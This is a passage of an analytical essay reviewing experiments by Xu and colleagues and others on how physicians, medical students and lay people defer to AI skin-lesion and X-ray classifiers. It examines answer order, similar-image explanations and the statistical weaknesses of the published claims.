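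When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any display, but it started at only 11.5% and so couldn't fall much. Lay people started at about 70% and lost 17 points with similar images, which is more than the physicians' entire starting accuracy. The small change among physicians is therefore weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that expertise protected them, or for Zewe's headline finding that clinicians caught the AI's errors.

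A proportional comparison is fairer, though still rough. The lay people lost about a quarter of their accuracy. About half of the physicians (76) first answered without the AI, and each saw an average of 2.5 wrong predictions. At the average accuracy rate, 22 of these roughly 190 decisions would have been right. Losing a quarter of those would mean five or six fewer correct answers, spread over four displays. The study could easily have missed an effect of that size. As in the chest X-ray experiment, a physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also not have changed the result.

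The answer form, which took three diagnoses, may also have protected the physicians from the AI's errors. With AI support, the share of answers that ranked the right diagnosis first rose by 21.5 percentage points, while the share that included it at all rose by 43.5 points. Many physicians must therefore have listed the AI's suggestion below a diagnosis of their own. Physicians who can add the AI's answer while keeping their own are less exposed to its errors than lay people who have to choose between two labels.

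There is some evidence that expertise has a real effect on how much people rely on the AI. Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers counted a person as "deferential" if the AI was also right on every image that person got right. By this measure, students were about seven percentage points more likely than physicians to be deferential.

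However, the measure does not distinguish following the AI from not knowing the answer. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of getting both of the images that the AI got wrong wrong as well, and would then count as deferential. For a lay person with 70% accuracy, the chance is 9%. The same flaw partly explains the finding that deferential people had been less accurate before they saw the AI, since people who know less are more likely to miss the images that the AI also misses.

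### Who answers first?

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Some diagnosed each image alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The others saw the AI's answer together with the image, and reconsidered after the answer had disappeared. A doctor who sees "melanoma" before she has looked closely may search the photograph for signs of melanoma, a tendency called anchoring. If she has already diagnosed a naevus, she has to resolve her disagreement with the AI.

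The order changed final accuracy by only 0.5 points among lay people and 2 points among physicians, and neither difference was statistically significant. According to the abstract, however, seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. Columbia DBMI also describes particularly strong deference among physicians who saw written explanations first.

Most of the evidence for this is the share of deferential participants. Among lay people, it was 8.4 percentage points higher for those who saw the AI first, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for other factors. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. But the 153 physicians were divided into eight groups of about 19, so 19 points amounts to three or four people. The two orders also differed in whether participants could see the AI's output when they gave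 their final answer.

The case for having doctors decide before they see the AI's answer is therefore weaker than the press coverage suggests, but there are other reasons to do it. A hospital that records a doctor's diagnosis before and after she sees the AI can count how often she abandons a correct answer, which is very hard to measure outside an experiment. Some doctors also may not need the AI once they have decided. In the 2020 skin cancer experiment, the most experienced raters gained 13.4 points from the AI's probabilities when they had been unsure and nothing when they had been confident. The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered, so this result is only a rough guide to when a doctor can skip the AI.

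If clinicians decided first, the system could also choose better cases to show. Xu and colleagues suggest showing similar cases when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. If the doctor had called the man's spot a naevus and the classifier had labelled it a melanoma, the screen could show the nearest examples of each. This would not help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, because only a disagreement would trigger the display. The study did not test such a display.

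### Does comparison lead to checking?

Like Solomon and colleagues, Xu and colleagues expect comparison to make people check. They recommend similar images for the general public because they "encourage active comparison rather than passive acceptance". Each of the three label-restricted experiments tests this idea to some extent. The table shows how much higher or lower accuracy was with the images than with the display in the second column. For the lay people, it compares the changes in accuracy instead.

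| Participants | Compared with | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 physicians, four examples | AI's answer alone | +5 points | 0 |
| 623 lay people, three similar images | prediction and confidence score | +2.3 points | −2.4 points |
| 220 physicians, one prototype | marked regions | −7.5 points | +2.5 points |

The last column does not show the clear gains we would expect if comparing cases helped people catch errors. Its only positive figure is small, not statistically significant, and measured against another explanation. The recommendation for the general public fits the results only if the alternative is a written explanation, which lowered lay people's performance by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. A prediction with a confidence score lowered it less than similar images did.

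Xu and colleagues' data also allow a more direct test, because three dermatologists had rated how accurate and informative the retrieved images were. If people were really comparing, poor matches should have made them more cautious when the AI was wrong. Instead, the published statistical model estimates that the loss was about seven points larger with poor matches than with good ones. The estimate is too imprecise to show that poor matches do extra harm, but it does not support the idea that people noticed them.

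Label restriction probably explains much of this. A classifier that mistakes a mole for a melanoma often does so because the mole looks like one, and the search then finds the melanomas that the mole most resembles. Xu and colleagues collected 8,686 images of melanomas and 24,746 of naevi, so a program could usually find a convincing match for either answer. A doctor could compare the images carefully and still conclude that the AI was right. The four typical examples in Solomon and colleagues' experiment were not chosen for their resemblance to the patient's X-ray, so they might expose a mismatch more easily, but they did not raise accuracy on cases the AI got wrong either.

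Seeing similar cases may still help clinicians confirm correct answers. A clinician who doubts a correct diagnosis might accept it after seeing four clear examples, and the five-point gain in that experiment on cases the AI got right is consistent with this, if it is real. Since a good AI is right most of the time, reducing under-reliance could help many patients. But it would not help clinicians catch the AI's errors, which is what a hospital buying the tool as a safeguard would need. The much larger gain in the EEG study doesn't settle whether similar cases have this effect, because its readers saw a prototype and the model's probabilities together.

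None of these experiments showed clinicians an AI answer beside the nearest cases, whatever their diagnosis, and also reported how well the clinicians did when the AI was wrong. Those cases could contradict the AI's answer, and the pathologists who tried the 2019 search tool asked for a similar display. But it would work only if doctors looked at the images. The raters in the 2020 experiment needed 16.5 seconds for each set of images and gradually stopped opening them.
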